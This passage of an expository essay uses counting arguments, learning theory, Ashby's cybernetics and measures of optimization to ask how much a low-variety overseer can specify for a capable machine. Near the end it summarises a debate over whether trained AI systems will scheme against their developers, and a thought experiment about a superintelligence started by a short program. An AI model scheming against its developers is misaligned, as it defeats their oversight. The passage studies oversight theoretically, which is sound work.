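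If the interpreter reports only whether the string meets both requirements, there are two cells again, and the acceptance set has 512 members. The logical entropy is then about 0.001, compared with 0.5 for "begins with a 1" alone, so the overseer has greatly reduced the number of distinctions by adding a requirement.

Rankings are the extreme case. "Read the string as a binary number, and the larger the better" puts every string in its own cell. That gives 1,048,576 cells, 20 bits by each of the first two measures, and a logical entropy of 0.999999. No criterion for these strings can score higher. But "the smaller the better" gets the same values, and so does a random ordering of the strings, because a partition records only which outcomes differ in rank, not which of them is better.

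For numerical scores, Ellerman also describes a version of logical entropy that weights each distinction by the square of the difference between the two scores. (It is a special case of a measure that the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in 1982.) It equals twice the variance of the scores, which is 5 for the palindrome score. For a pass worth 1 and a fail worth 0, it is the ordinary logical entropy. Under this weighting, a string with 10 points differs more from one with 2 than from one with 9. But if the overseer awards ten points per pair, so that the maximum is 100, the measure rises from 5 to 500 without any change in how the strings compare. It describes the spread of the scores and wouldn't work as a count of distinctions.

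### Should variety follow the partition?

There is a good case that the variety of a specification should depend only on the partition it makes. The short and long statements of the palindrome criterion sort the strings identically, and so would a complete list of the palindromes, which needs 20,480 digits. It therefore seems reasonable to give all three texts the same variety. This approach also avoids having to look for the shortest program.

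The partition also depends on what the interpreter does with the text. Someone who converts the strings to decimal before checking them will get a different partition from the same words, and the measures will change whenever the cell sizes do.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby asks whether a family of five is a simple system of five parts or a very complex one of 10²⁵ atoms. He answers that a system's "largeness" must refer to "the number of distinctions made". The variety of a criterion need not depend, however, on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose each string could appear in any of eight colours. There would be eight times as many outcomes and 64 times as many distinctions, but a criterion that ignored colour would divide the outcomes in the same proportions as before, so none of the three measures would change.

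These measures depend only on proportions. If you swap an accepted string for a rejected one, the cells keep their sizes and all three measures stay the same. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes a related criticism of Hill numbers, which ignore how similar the species are to each other. Replacing the palindromes with 1,024 strings chosen at random would give identical figures. A table of verdicts made by tossing a coin for every string would accept about half of them, so its figures would be almost the same as those for "begins with a 1", even though the table almost certainly has no short description.

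Counting only the distinctions between neighbours, meaning strings that differ in a single digit, doesn't fix this, because the count isn't a reliable guide to how hard a criterion is to state. We would expect an intricate criterion to separate many neighbours, and two of the examples fit that expectation. Of the 10,485,760 pairs of neighbours, "begins with a 1" separates 524,288, while the coin-toss table separates about half. But "contains an even number of 1s" is a short and simple rule, and it separates every pair, because changing any digit changes the verdict.

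There are about 2^1,048,575 ways to divide the strings into two cells, and counting cells assigns 1 bit to every such division. That 1 bit is the most information a verdict can give about an outcome once the machine already has the criterion. An overseer who wanted the machine to follow the coin-toss table would have to send it about a million bits. The difference matters for the argument about overseers, because if 1 bit of variety were enough to write a specification, anyone who could say yes or no could write any yes/no specification, and the worry about low-variety overseers would disappear.

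## How few partitions short specifications can produce

The coin-toss table needs about a million bits because there are far more ways to sort outcomes than there are short texts. A counting argument makes this exact. It has three premises:

1. There are at most 2^(L+1) − 1 texts of L bits or fewer.
2. A fixed interpreter turns each text into at most one partition of the outcomes.
3. N outcomes allow 2^N yes/no criteria, and usually many more partitions if there can be any number of cells.

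Texts of L bits or fewer can therefore express at most 2^(L+1) − 1 of the 2^N criteria, which is a tiny share when L is much smaller than N.

The number of texts is the sum of one empty text, two texts of one bit, four of two bits and so on, up to 2^L texts of L bits. A prefix code allows only about half as many. There are 2^N criteria because each of the N outcomes can receive one of two verdicts.

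Mathematicians call the number of partitions of N things the *Bell number* of N. For four outcomes it is 15, which you can check by counting the partitions according to how many outcomes share a cell with the fourth. If the fourth is alone, the other three form any of 5 partitions. If it shares with one other, there are 3 choices of companion and 2 partitions of the remaining pair, which makes 6. Sharing with two others gives 3 more partitions, and sharing with all three gives 1. Four outcomes have 16 yes/no criteria, one more than the number of partitions, which is possible because a criterion and its opposite make the same partition. With five outcomes there are 52 partitions and only 32 criteria, and the gap grows quickly as outcomes are added.

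### From sixteen outcomes to a million

Sixteen outcomes allow 65,536 yes/no criteria and 10,480,142,147 partitions. The second figure comes from *Bell or exponential numbers*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). There are only 1,023 texts of nine bits or fewer, so they can express at most one in 64 of the criteria, or one in ten million of the partitions. There are 65,535 texts of up to fifteen bits, so even if each expressed a different criterion, one criterion would be left over. With sixteen bits, the overseer can list the verdict for each outcome. Covering every partition takes texts of up to 33 bits.

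There are 2^1,048,576 possible criteria for accepting or rejecting the 1,048,576 strings of twenty binary digits. An overseer who may write one page of up to 2,000 characters, or 16,000 bits, has fewer than 2^16,001 texts to choose from, so the page can express at most a 2^−1,032,575 share of the criteria. As a decimal, this fraction starts with more than 310,000 zeros after the point.

A list of the verdicts on every string would fit on 66 such pages, so the committee with 300-page standards could have written any criterion at all for these strings. But every extra digit doubles the length of the list, and at 23 digits 300 pages are no longer enough. At 300 digits the list would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

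For any fixed interpreter, fewer than one in 2^(k−1) of the criteria have a text at least *k* bits shorter than the full list of verdicts. With *k* = 21, that is fewer than one in a million. So for nearly all criteria, no wording can save even three ASCII characters (21 bits). But this doesn't prove that any particular criterion lacks a short text, and for any criterion there is some interpreter that would express it in a single bit.

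The number of texts is higher than the number of criteria the overseer can express, because most strings of bits aren't sentences and many sentences mean the same thing. For example, "Reads the same backwards" and its 680-bit paraphrase count as two texts but express one criterion.

The argument limits what the overseer can achieve by varying the text while everything else that affects the verdicts stays the same. A short text like "accept whatever is on the list in the drawer" therefore doesn't get around the premise about the interpreter. The same words produce a different partition only if someone changes the list, and the list is one of the things that must stay the same.

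The count of criteria is the most questionable premise. It includes every possible set of strings, even those no one could have a reason to want, and it depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Adding the eight colours from the earlier example would raise the count to 2^8,388,608 and reduce the share that one page can specify to 2^−8,372,607, even for an overseer who doesn't care about colour. So the size of these exponents doesn't measure how serious an overseer's problem is.

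### Allowing mistakes

Perhaps the overseer doesn't need to get every verdict right. A text that is allowed to be wrong about 10% of the strings can approximate many criteria, so we need to count how many.

Start from any criterion and reverse its verdict on at most 10% of the N strings. The number of criteria you can reach this way is at most 2^(*h*N), where *h* is the *binary entropy* of the error rate *c*:

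*h* = *c* log₂(1/*c*) + (1 − *c*) log₂(1/(1 − *c*))

This is the Shannon entropy of a partition whose two cells hold shares *c* and 1 − *c*. For *c* = 0.1 it is 0.469, so each text can stand in for at most about 2^491,778 criteria. For a collection of texts to come within 10% of every criterion, the number of texts multiplied by 2^491,778 must be at least 2^1,048,576. *A packing lemma for VCN_k-dimension and learning high-dimensional data* (2025) uses the same step to show that any such collection must be large. Dividing 2^1,048,576 by 2^491,778 gives a minimum of about 2^556,798 texts, so some criteria need about 557,000 bits. Most do, because there are too few shorter texts to cover even half the criteria.

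The same formula gives the length for other error rates.

| Share of strings the text may get wrong | Bits that most criteria still need |
|---|---|
| none | about 1,049,000 |
| 1% | about 964,000 |
| 10% | about 557,000 |
| 25% | about 198,000 |
| 40% | about 30,000 |

For most criteria, then, no 16,000-bit page can get even 60% of the verdicts right. One of two trivial rules, "accept everything" or "reject everything", always gets at least half of them right.

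Allowing mistakes lets short texts cover a larger share of the criteria when there are few outcomes. With sixteen outcomes, a text that may be wrong about one of them can stand in for 17 criteria, so the 1,023 short texts could cover at most 17,391 of the 65,536 criteria. If a text may be wrong about up to two outcomes, it can stand in for 137 criteria. Since 1,023 times 137 is more than 65,536, counting no longer rules out covering them all.

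An error rate over all outcomes is a poor standard for a demanding criterion, though. "Reject everything" disagrees with the palindrome criterion on only 1,024 strings, an error rate of 0.1%, but it is useless to anyone who wants a palindrome. The kind of mistake matters. An adequate specification can wrongly reject most good outcomes as long as it accepts at least one and no bad ones, so it doesn't have to classify every outcome correctly.

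### Verdicts on a few chosen outcomes

An overseer may care about only a few thousand of the strings and hope that a short text could produce any pattern of verdicts on them. Learning theory, the mathematics of inferring rules from examples, has a measure of how far this is possible.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of a man of "medium build", defined as weighing 150 to 185 pounds and standing 5'4" to 6'0" tall. On a chart of weight against height, this definition is a rectangle. Suppose we may use any rectangle with sides parallel to the axes as the criterion, and we plot four men at the points of a diamond. Whichever of the four we want to accept, some rectangle contains exactly those men. With five men, however we plot them, at least one choice is impossible. We can pick four of them who include the heaviest,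 lightest, tallest and shortest, and any rectangle that contains those four also contains the fifth.

A class of criteria *shatters* a set of outcomes if it can produce every pattern of verdicts on them. The *VC dimension* of the class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. The VC dimension of upright rectangles is 4, although there are infinitely many of them.

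To shatter *d* outcomes, a class must produce all 2^*d* patterns of verdicts on them, and each pattern needs its own criterion. Blumer and colleagues therefore conclude that the VC dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of criteria. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) texts of L bits or fewer, so they can shatter at most L outcomes. For example, the 1,023 texts of up to nine bits could produce all 512 patterns on nine outcomes, but not all 1,024 patterns on ten. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) includes as an exercise the general rule that M criteria can label *n* outcomes in at most M or 2^*n* ways, whichever is smaller.

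So for any 16,001 strings the overseer cares about, there is at least one pattern of verdicts that no 16,000-bit page can produce. Pages of that length can produce every pattern of verdicts on 16,000 strings chosen in advance, if the interpreter reads the page as a list of those verdicts.

Length limits how flexible a set of criteria can be, but most classes fall well short of that limit. Suppose the overseer gives each of the twenty digits a weight, adds up the weights wherever the digit is 1, and accepts the string if the total is high enough. Blumer and colleagues cite bounds that put the number of such criteria between 2^190 and 2^400. Counting alone would therefore allow a VC dimension of at least 190, but their geometric argument shows that it is at most 21. They call counting the concepts "too crude a measure" in some cases like this one.

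### Guessing a short criterion from examples

The scarcity of short texts also makes a short criterion easier to infer from examples. Suppose the overseer has in mind a criterion that fits in 192 bits, the ASCII length of "Reads the same backwards", and shows a machine only the verdicts on some randomly chosen strings. The machine looks for any text of up to 192 bits that agrees with all of those verdicts.

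A candidate that is wrong about more than 10% of strings has less than a 90% chance of agreeing with each new example, so its chance of surviving *m* examples is less than 0.9^*m*. There are fewer than 2^193 candidates to eliminate. Blumer and colleagues turn this into a bound, often called the Occam bound. For a class with |H| criteria,

*m* = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every surviving candidate has an error rate of at most ε. For 192-bit texts, an error rate of 10% and a 1% risk of failure, this is 1,384 examples. A full page of 16,000 bits takes about 111,000. For a class that contains every criterion on the strings, the formula asks for more than seven million examples, and only about a million strings exist.

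The guarantee is weak for strict criteria. A random sample of 1,384 strings contains one or two palindromes on average. Sometimes it contains none, and then the text "reject everything" fits the sample perfectly. That text has an error rate of 0.1%, so it satisfies the bound even though it rejects every palindrome.

The name comes from Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. The same four researchers had shown in *Occam's razor* (1987) that an efficient method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is enough for efficient learning. But the formula contains the number of criteria in the class, not the length of any one criterion. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) criticises the 1987 argument because measures like VC dimension apply to classes of hypotheses, and a small class may consist entirely of complicated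 ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) similarly notes that a few very complex hypotheses get the same favourable bound as a few simple ones.

By contrast, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats a small class as equivalent to one in which every hypothesis has a succinct description. The two views are compatible. In the example of the committee with two 300-page standards, the class has two members, so by the formula 53 examples are enough to settle which standard the committee chose, to within a 10% error rate. Anyone who already has both documents can also describe either standard succinctly. The Occam bound therefore depends on the committee's choice bits, C, not on the length of the standard it adopts.

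### Answering questions

So far the overseer writes one text and stops. In practice, a machine could ask about cases that the text leaves unclear, and each question could depend on the earlier answers.

Asking the overseer questions helps, but only by as much information as the answers contain. If the interpreter is fixed, the text and the answers so far determine the next question, so the questions themselves add nothing to the count. A text of L bits or fewer followed by *q* yes/no answers can lead to at most 2^*q* times as many criteria as the text alone, so a 16,000-bit page and a thousand answers can reach no more criteria than a 17,000-bit page could. A longer reply counts as one yes/no answer for each bit of its length.

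To be able to specify any criterion on the twenty-digit strings, an overseer with one page would, in the worst case, have to answer about 1,032,576 further questions. At one answer a second, day and night, this would take twelve days. For strings of forty digits, it would take about 35,000 years.

Well-chosen questions are still far more efficient than random examples. If the overseer has one of fewer than 2^193 criteria in mind, the machine can identify it exactly with at most 193 answers by halving the possibilities with each question, as in Rota's story about the Devil. The Occam bound required 1,384 verdicts on random examples just to get within 10%. By choosing its questions, the machine avoids wasting answers on things it could have predicted, though the choice itself adds no information about what the overseer wants.

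### The criteria that people want

The most serious objection to applying the counting argument to overseers is that people don't pick their criteria at random from the full set. Nearly all of the 2^1,048,576 criteria accept between 49% and 51% of the strings, in no particular pattern, and hardly anyone would want one of those. Restricting the choice to demanding criteria makes the problem much smaller. If the overseer and the interpreter agree beforehand that exactly 1,024 strings will pass, about 2^11,710 criteria remain, few enough for each to have its own 16,000-bit page of text.

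People's criteria also tend to have patterns. If they didn't, learning from examples would be impossible. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. For yes/no verdicts, that means getting half of them right. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates how strange it is to weight all labellings equally. A thousand years of blue skies would then give us no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow rather than a green one.

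Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real labels look like uniform random draws. They trained neural networks on several tables of data and two standard collections of labelled images, then used the networks to compress the labels. A network assigns a probability to each possible label, and a suitable code represents more probable labels with fewer bits. They also counted the bits needed to store the compressed network and the decoding program. For both image collections and most of the tables, the total was well below the length of the plain list of labels. Uniformly random labels could almost never be compressed this much, so the team rejected with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly.

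This is good evidence that the criteria people use in ordinary classification are atypical, but weaker evidence about everything an overseer might want to specify. People assembled these collections to train models, and probably would have stopped using any that no model could learn from. Also, a list of labels can be very compressible and still have no description that fits on a page.

Counting has misled people in a related debate. AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises the argument that trained AI systems will probably scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than don't. The essay parodies this argument with a neural network trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions from problems to sums has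 more than 430 million digits. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 training problems get most of the others wrong. In practice such networks generalise, although by the parody's logic this one should have failed on new problems.

The essay attributes the error to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour one. The counting argument about specifications doesn't depend on this rule, since it only compares the number of texts with the number of criteria. But anyone who concludes that the criterion an overseer wants probably can't be specified by any of those texts is using the rule, or needs some other reason to think that this criterion is typical. Addition is a counterexample to that inference. The number of functions it is drawn from has 430 million digits, yet "add the two numbers" specifies it in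 19 characters.

Some reasonable criteria also have no short text. Suppose a company has 1,048,576 customers and wants a machine to phone only those who have agreed to be called. If about half have agreed and their choices follow no pattern, the set of acceptable calls is as irregular as the coin-toss table, and the company would need about a million bits to write it down. "Phone only the people who agreed" is short, but it works only if the machine can find out who agreed. The missing million bits then come from the customers, one bit from each.

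## Bits spent choosing a criterion and bits of selection it exerts

The company that wants to phone only willing customers needs only a short instruction because the customers supply the missing million bits. Ashby described this kind of help in general terms. To apply his account to an overseer, we need to separate how much choice the overseer exercises from how far the chosen criterion narrows the outcomes.

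The choice bits, C, measure the choice by how many criteria the overseer could have issued. The *selection bits*, S, measure the narrowing:

S = log₂(N/|A|)

where N is the number of outcomes and |A| is the number the criterion accepts. Every extra bit halves the acceptance set, and a criterion that accepts everything has an S of zero.

C depends on the whole menu of criteria, while S depends on the criterion the overseer picks, so either can be larger. The table compares C and S for five menus of criteria that apply to twenty-digit strings.

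| Criteria the overseer may issue | C | S of each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Reads the same backwards", and nothing else | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| "Begins with a 1" or "begins with a 0" | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| "Is all zeros" or "is all ones" | 1 bit | 20 bits |
| A demand for a 1 or a 0 in any one of the twenty positions | 5.32 bits | 1 bit |
| A demand for any one particular string | 20 bits | 20 bits |

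Suppose an overseer sets a criterion for binary strings of 20 digits. If the overseer can demand either all zeros or all ones, choosing between them takes 1 bit and exerts 20 bits of selection, because only one string passes. If the overseer can instead fix the value of any one digit, there are forty criteria to choose from, so the choice takes about 5.3 bits, but it exerts only 1 bit of selection because half the strings pass.

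C can exceed S in that last case only because the criteria overlap. (A string can begin with a 1 and also end with a 1.) Suppose instead that no outcome satisfies two criteria on the menu. A criterion with S selection bits accepts a share 2^(−S) of the outcomes, and shares that don't overlap can't add up to more than 1, so

2^(−S₁) + 2^(−S₂) + … ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality again, with selection bits in place of text lengths. For example, if every criterion has an S of 10, the menu can hold at most 1,024 criteria, so C is at most 10.

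Nothing similar stops S from exceeding C. When it does, somebody or something other than the overseer has done the rest of the selecting.

### Who does the rest of the selecting

Ashby measures a design by how far it reduces the variety of possible machines. One of his exercises in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* concerns three resistances of 10, 20 or 30 ohms each, wired in parallel. There are 27 ways to set them, or 4.75 bits. The order doesn't affect the combined resistance, so only ten combined values are possible. A designer who cares only about the combined value needs to supply only 3.32 bits and can leave the order to whoever builds the circuit.

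Ashby's word for selection from another source is *supplementation*. For example, a husband choosing a car decides that it must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest to his wife, who narrows the list to two models and tosses a coin. A Roman general would make many decisions himself and leave the others to the flight of the next flock of birds.

The coin toss carries no information about cars, and the birds carry none about battles. They can still be used to make the final choice if every option left on the list is good enough, but otherwise they may pick a bad one. Similarly, an overseer whose criterion has a large S doesn't need a well-informed helper to choose among the outcomes it accepts, provided that all of them are good. If some are bad, the overseer is relying on the helper's judgement as well as its labour.

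### The catalogue and the thermostat

Ashby applies the same idea on a larger scale when he discusses amplifiers. A crane driver lifts a locomotive by moving a handle, but coal provides nearly all the energy. Ashby compares this to a boy who manages heavy weights only because his father does the lifting.

His first example of amplified regulation is a man whose apparatus suffers from fluctuations in the mains voltage. They arrive hundreds of times a second, far too fast for him to correct by hand. He has a manufacturer's catalogue that lists a television set, a mains stabiliser and a frequency changer. He picks the stabiliser, a choice of 1.58 bits, and it keeps the voltage steady. If there are a hundred fluctuations a second and each needs a one-bit correction, the stabiliser performs more than three billion bits of selection in a year.

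Ashby expected readers to dismiss this case because the man so obviously depends on the manufacturer's skill. He replied that this dependence was no more blatant than the crane driver's dependence on a power supply, and moved on to a case where the owner does the design himself.

The owner of a water bath wants it kept at a certain temperature, which takes a hundred corrections a day. Each correction is a choice between heating and cooling, or 1 bit, so a year's corrections take 36,500 bits. The owner could probably make them all himself but would find it inconvenient. Ashby supposes that the owner can instead make a thermostat, which takes 1,000 bits of selection. The thermostat then makes the year's 36,500 corrections, amplifying the owner's selection by a factor of about 36.

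Repetition makes the saving possible. The year's disturbances can form 2^36,500 different sequences, but each disturbance is one of the same two kinds, and the same response works each time. Ashby regards this as a constraint that the designer can exploit. An observatory preparing for a supernova gets no such benefit, because its director is unlikely to see two in a lifetime.

The factor of 36 depends on how long the thermostat lasts. If it lasts a second year, the factor doubles to 73 with no further design. If it breaks after ten days, it has made 1,000 corrections and the owner has gained nothing.

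Setting a standard for the whole year is also a separate decision from setting one for each correction. Ashby points out that one win from three lottery tickets is a good result, but one acquittal from three murder trials is a bad one. If heating and cooling are equally likely to be right on each occasion, "never make a wrong correction all year" has an S of 36,500 bits and "be right at least 90% of the time" has an S of about 19,400, and neither figure has much to do with the length of the sentence that states the standard.

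### Why the law survives

The owner can use 1,000 bits to control 36,500 bits of disturbance without violating the law of requisite variety, because the law limits the regulator, which here is the thermostat. The thermostat can produce 2^36,500 different sequences of responses in a year, as many as there are sequences of disturbances. The information about which response to give comes from the water through the thermometer and never passes through the owner.

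The owner acts at an earlier stage, selecting among possible machines. Ashby's law applies there too, so the owner needs enough variety to single out a thermostat from everything else he might have built. Ashby compares this with the crane, where energy is conserved both when the driver moves the handle and when the engine lifts the load. His law forbids direct magnification of regulation within a stage, but he says it "does not prohibit supplementation" between stages.

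In the three-by-three table from Ashby's game, R's winning plan is one of 27 possible plans, so specifying it takes 4.75 bits, the same as choosing three single moves at 1.58 bits each. Someone who expects to play only three rounds gains nothing by building a machine to follow the plan. After 300 rounds, however, the machine has made about 475 bits of correct moves from the original 4.75-bit specification.

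Ashby thought that this process could achieve a great deal. An animal's genes build a brain that learns, and the environment provides much of the detail of the animal's responses. The adult becomes a better regulator than the genes could have specified directly. He asked whether people might do the same and build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

### Choosing where to go

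Someone would still have to give a machine like that a target. In Ashby's diagram of this, the disturbances affect both the outcome and the regulator, while the controller sends instructions only to the regulator. If the regulator is perfect, the controller can also set a sequence of targets, such as *a, b, a, c, c, a*, and get exactly that sequence regardless of the disturbances.

In one of the exercises, the controller is meant to send 20 bits a second to the outcome, and disturbances would add 2 bits a second of unwanted variation if the regulator did nothing. The regulator therefore has to receive at least 2 bits a second about the disturbances and 20 from the controller, and it needs a capacity of 22 bits a second to act on both. If the disturbances instead added 2,000 bits a second, the regulator would need a capacity of 2,020, but the controller would still send only 20, because it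 needs variety only for the targets.

C bounds how many destinations the overseer can choose among, and S measures how narrow each one is.

For example, a lift passenger facing eight buttons has 3 choice bits. If the shaft is 30 metres high and the lift stops within a centimetre of the right level, it hits a 2-centimetre target in 3,000 centimetres, so S is about 10.6 bits. Better machinery could bring the lift within a millimetre and raise S to 13.9 bits, but the passenger could still choose only among the eight floors.

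A low-variety overseer with a capable machine is in a similar position. The machine can make S very large without adding to the outcomes the overseer can choose from. Whether those outcomes include the one the overseer wants depends on what a short criterion can single out.

### Optimization can't grow with distance

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, proved in 2022 that an agent can't apply more bits of optimization to something far away than it applies to its own direct outputs. This seems at first to contradict Ashby's amplification.

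Wentworth measures optimization by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes. If Q gives the probabilities without the optimizer and P gives them with it, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes *x* of

P(*x*) log₂(P(*x*)/Q(*x*))

In his example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. Someone tips the box on its side and shakes it, and the marble ends up in one of the four lowest slots. Each of these now has a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/16, so the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The selection bits of "in one of the four lowest slots" are also log₂(16/4) = 2. In general, if all outcomes are equally likely without the optimizer, S is the smallest divergence that guarantees an acceptable outcome. The divergence is larger if the optimizer favours some acceptable outcomes over others.

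For the proof, let *x* be the optimizer's output and *y* the next thing it affects. Write D(*x*) for the divergence of *x*, and D(*y* given *x*) for the average divergence that remains in *y* once *x* is known. The divergence of the pair splits up in two ways:

D(*x*, *y*) = D(*x*) + D(*y* given *x*)

D(*x*, *y*) = D(*y*) + D(*x* given *y*)

The theorem assumes that the two cases differ only in the optimizer, and that the rest of the world turns outputs into effects the same way in both. So D(*y* given *x*) is zero. A divergence is never negative, so D(*x* given *y*) is at least zero. Therefore D(*y*) is at most D(*x*), and repeating the argument extends the result to anything further down the chain.

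Suppose someone picks a string of twenty binary digits that would otherwise have been coin tosses, and sends it down a noisy line. The divergence is 20 bits at the sender's end. If the line gets each digit wrong 10% of the time, the divergence at the receiving end is 10.6 bits. Sending the output through a second line of the same quality raises the overall error rate to 18% and reduces the divergence to 6.4 bits.

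Readers of the proof pointed out that information theorists already knew the result as a version of the second law of thermodynamics. Wentworth's contribution was to apply it to agents.

### Two baselines for one thermostat

A 1,000-bit design can lead to 36,500 bits of correct responses even if optimization can't grow, because Ashby and Wentworth compare the result with different baselines. Ashby's figure measures how surprising a year of correct responses would be if a coin decided each one. The probability of 36,500 correct tosses in a row is 2^(−36,500).

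For Wentworth's theorem, the baseline must replace only the owner's design and keep everything else, including the workshop that builds whatever the design describes. If the workshop received 1,000 random bits instead, it would build the owner's thermostat with probability 2^(−1,000). A perfect year is therefore at least that likely without the owner, so the owner can claim at most 1,000 bits of optimization for it. Similarly, someone who picked at random from the three-item catalogue would get the stabiliser one time in three, so the buyer can claim only 1.58 bits. Both baselines are legitimate, Ashby's for measuring how much regulation took place and Wentworth's for deciding how much of it to credit to the person who started it.

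In the discussion under the proof, a reader raised the case of someone who sends a few lines of code to a distant server and starts a superintelligence that reshapes the world. By Wentworth's measure this is a fairly small amount of optimization, because there is some chance of typing those lines at random. The reply was that this is true, but the sender doesn't get to choose what the superintelligence optimizes for. Steering it towards a specific target would take more bits.

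For example, suppose the code is 400 characters long. It then has 3,200 bits in ASCII, and random typing would produce it with a probability of 2^(−3,200). All those bits have gone into getting this program instead of gibberish. If the program has one built-in goal, the sender can only choose whether to start it, which is 1 choice bit. If an improved program reads another 20 bits as a description of its goal, the sender can choose from up to 1,048,576 goals, but has to send those 20 bits. Each goal might fix the position of every atom on Earth, so S could be extremely large in both cases.

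This exchange is at least as important as the theorem for the argument about overseers. A person who gives a powerful machine a short instruction may have had only two options, so seeing the machine carry it out is not enough to conclude that the person has great control.

The theorem is weaker if the baseline isn't random. Another reader imagined a video game that accepts 10,000 yes/no inputs a second. An hour of play is 36 million bits, so whatever a player brings about must have had a probability of at least 2^(−36,000,000) with random inputs. Others objected that when the player walks away, the game receives no inputs rather than random ones. Against that baseline, any key press has an infinite divergence, and the theorem no longer limits anything. The proof works for every baseline but doesn't determine which one to use, so a figure for "bits of optimization" means little until someone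 states the baseline.

Information about the world can also let a few bits exert more selection. Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization an agent could gain by observing one bit, and dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, answered "arbitrarily many". In the example, if the start of an agent's action matches a secret key, the rest of the action is copied to the target.

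Suppose the key is one binary digit, the rest of the action is 1,000 binary digits, and a wrong key leaves the target random. Someone who guesses the key achieves a divergence of about 499 bits, and someone who has seen it achieves 1,000. One bit of observation therefore adds about 501 bits of optimization. But the agent still has to supply the other 1,000 digits, so seeing the key doesn't let someone who can specify only a few digits choose among more outcomes.

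### Other measures of optimization

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure closer to S. It requires ranking the outcomes from worst to best. You divide the total number of outcomes by the number at least as good as the one that occurred, then take the base-2 logarithm. The second-best of eight outcomes gets log₂(8/2), or 2 bits.

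On Yudkowsky's measure, a machine that produces a string with the top palindrome score of 10 gets 10 bits, because 1,024 strings score that high. A score of 9 gives 6.5 bits, and a score of 5 gives only 0.7. For the top score, the result equals S, the selection bits of the palindrome criterion. But S describes what the overseer demanded, while Yudkowsky's measure describes what the machine achieved, which may be less.

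Yudkowsky noticed the same ambiguity about credit that arises with Ashby's thermostat. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the chess program once, but the computer had to solve a new problem in each game. People judging the programmers would give them no more credit for a thousand wins than for writing the program.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews this measure and replaces the plain count with the default probability of doing at least as well. In the comments, one reader objected with an example of two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The measure assigns vastly more optimization to the first button, although both are equally easy to press.

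The objection is a good one if the measure is meant to describe the person pressing the button. With two buttons, that person has at most 1 choice bit, and whoever wired them up is responsible for the rest. But the figure is correct as a measure of how narrow the result is. The example shows the error of using S as if it were C.

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so the review also tries to use *utilities*, numerical scores for how much an agent values each outcome, but this is difficult. One version calculates the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with utilities measured relative to the worst outcome. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, achieving the best one counts as 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the figure to 1.58 bits, even though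 that outcome can never happen.

Another version, based on earlier work by Wentworth, converts utilities into code lengths. The extra bits that one action achieves over another then equal its extra expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits, even though the agent's preferences are the same. Selection bits avoid these problems because an outcome either meets the criterion or doesn't, but for the same reason they can't distinguish an outcome that narrowly fails from one that fails badly.

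*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of behaviour instead of results. It is based on how much better you can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, with some level of competence, than by assuming that it chooses at random. A system that picks the favoured of two options nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits per choice, and one that tosses a coin scores zero. This measure could help an overseer check whether a machine is pursuing the criterion it was given, which S can't do.

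### Weighting the outcomes

S as defined here weights every outcome equally. If some outcomes are more likely than others by default, the natural replacement is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the default probability of an acceptable outcome. Suppose a water bath must stay between 36 and 37 °C. If all temperatures from 0 to 100 °C count equally, the criterion accepts a hundredth of the range, and S is 6.6 bits. If the bath stands in a warm room and would be between 36 and 37 °C a quarter of the time anyway, the replacement gives 2 bits.

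Neither weighting suits every purpose. The reader who proposed the two buttons remarked that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the same request can count as a little optimization or a lot. Equal weights at least let us compare criteria without first predicting what would happen if nobody intervened. The weighting has no effect on C, because the number of criteria an overseer could have issued doesn't depend on how likely anything is to satisfy them.

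## Which outcomes a short criterion can single out

On strings of 1,000 binary digits, the 192-bit criterion "Reads the same backwards" exerts 500 selection bits. It also gives every accepted string a short description, because the criterion and the first 500 digits, 692 bits in all, are enough to work out the rest.

As with palindromes, whenever a criterion provides more selection bits than its text contains, every outcome it accepts has a description shorter than the outcome itself, apart from small overheads.

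### Naming an outcome by its place in a list

Suppose the outcomes are strings of *n* bits, and a criterion with acceptance set A accepts the string *x*. Let K(A) be the length of the shortest program that lists the members of A and then halts. You can describe *x* in two parts:

1. the program that lists A
2. the position of *x* in that list, which takes log₂|A| bits, rounded up.

The shortest description of *x* can't be longer than this one, so

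K(*x*) ≤ K(A) + log₂|A| + a small term

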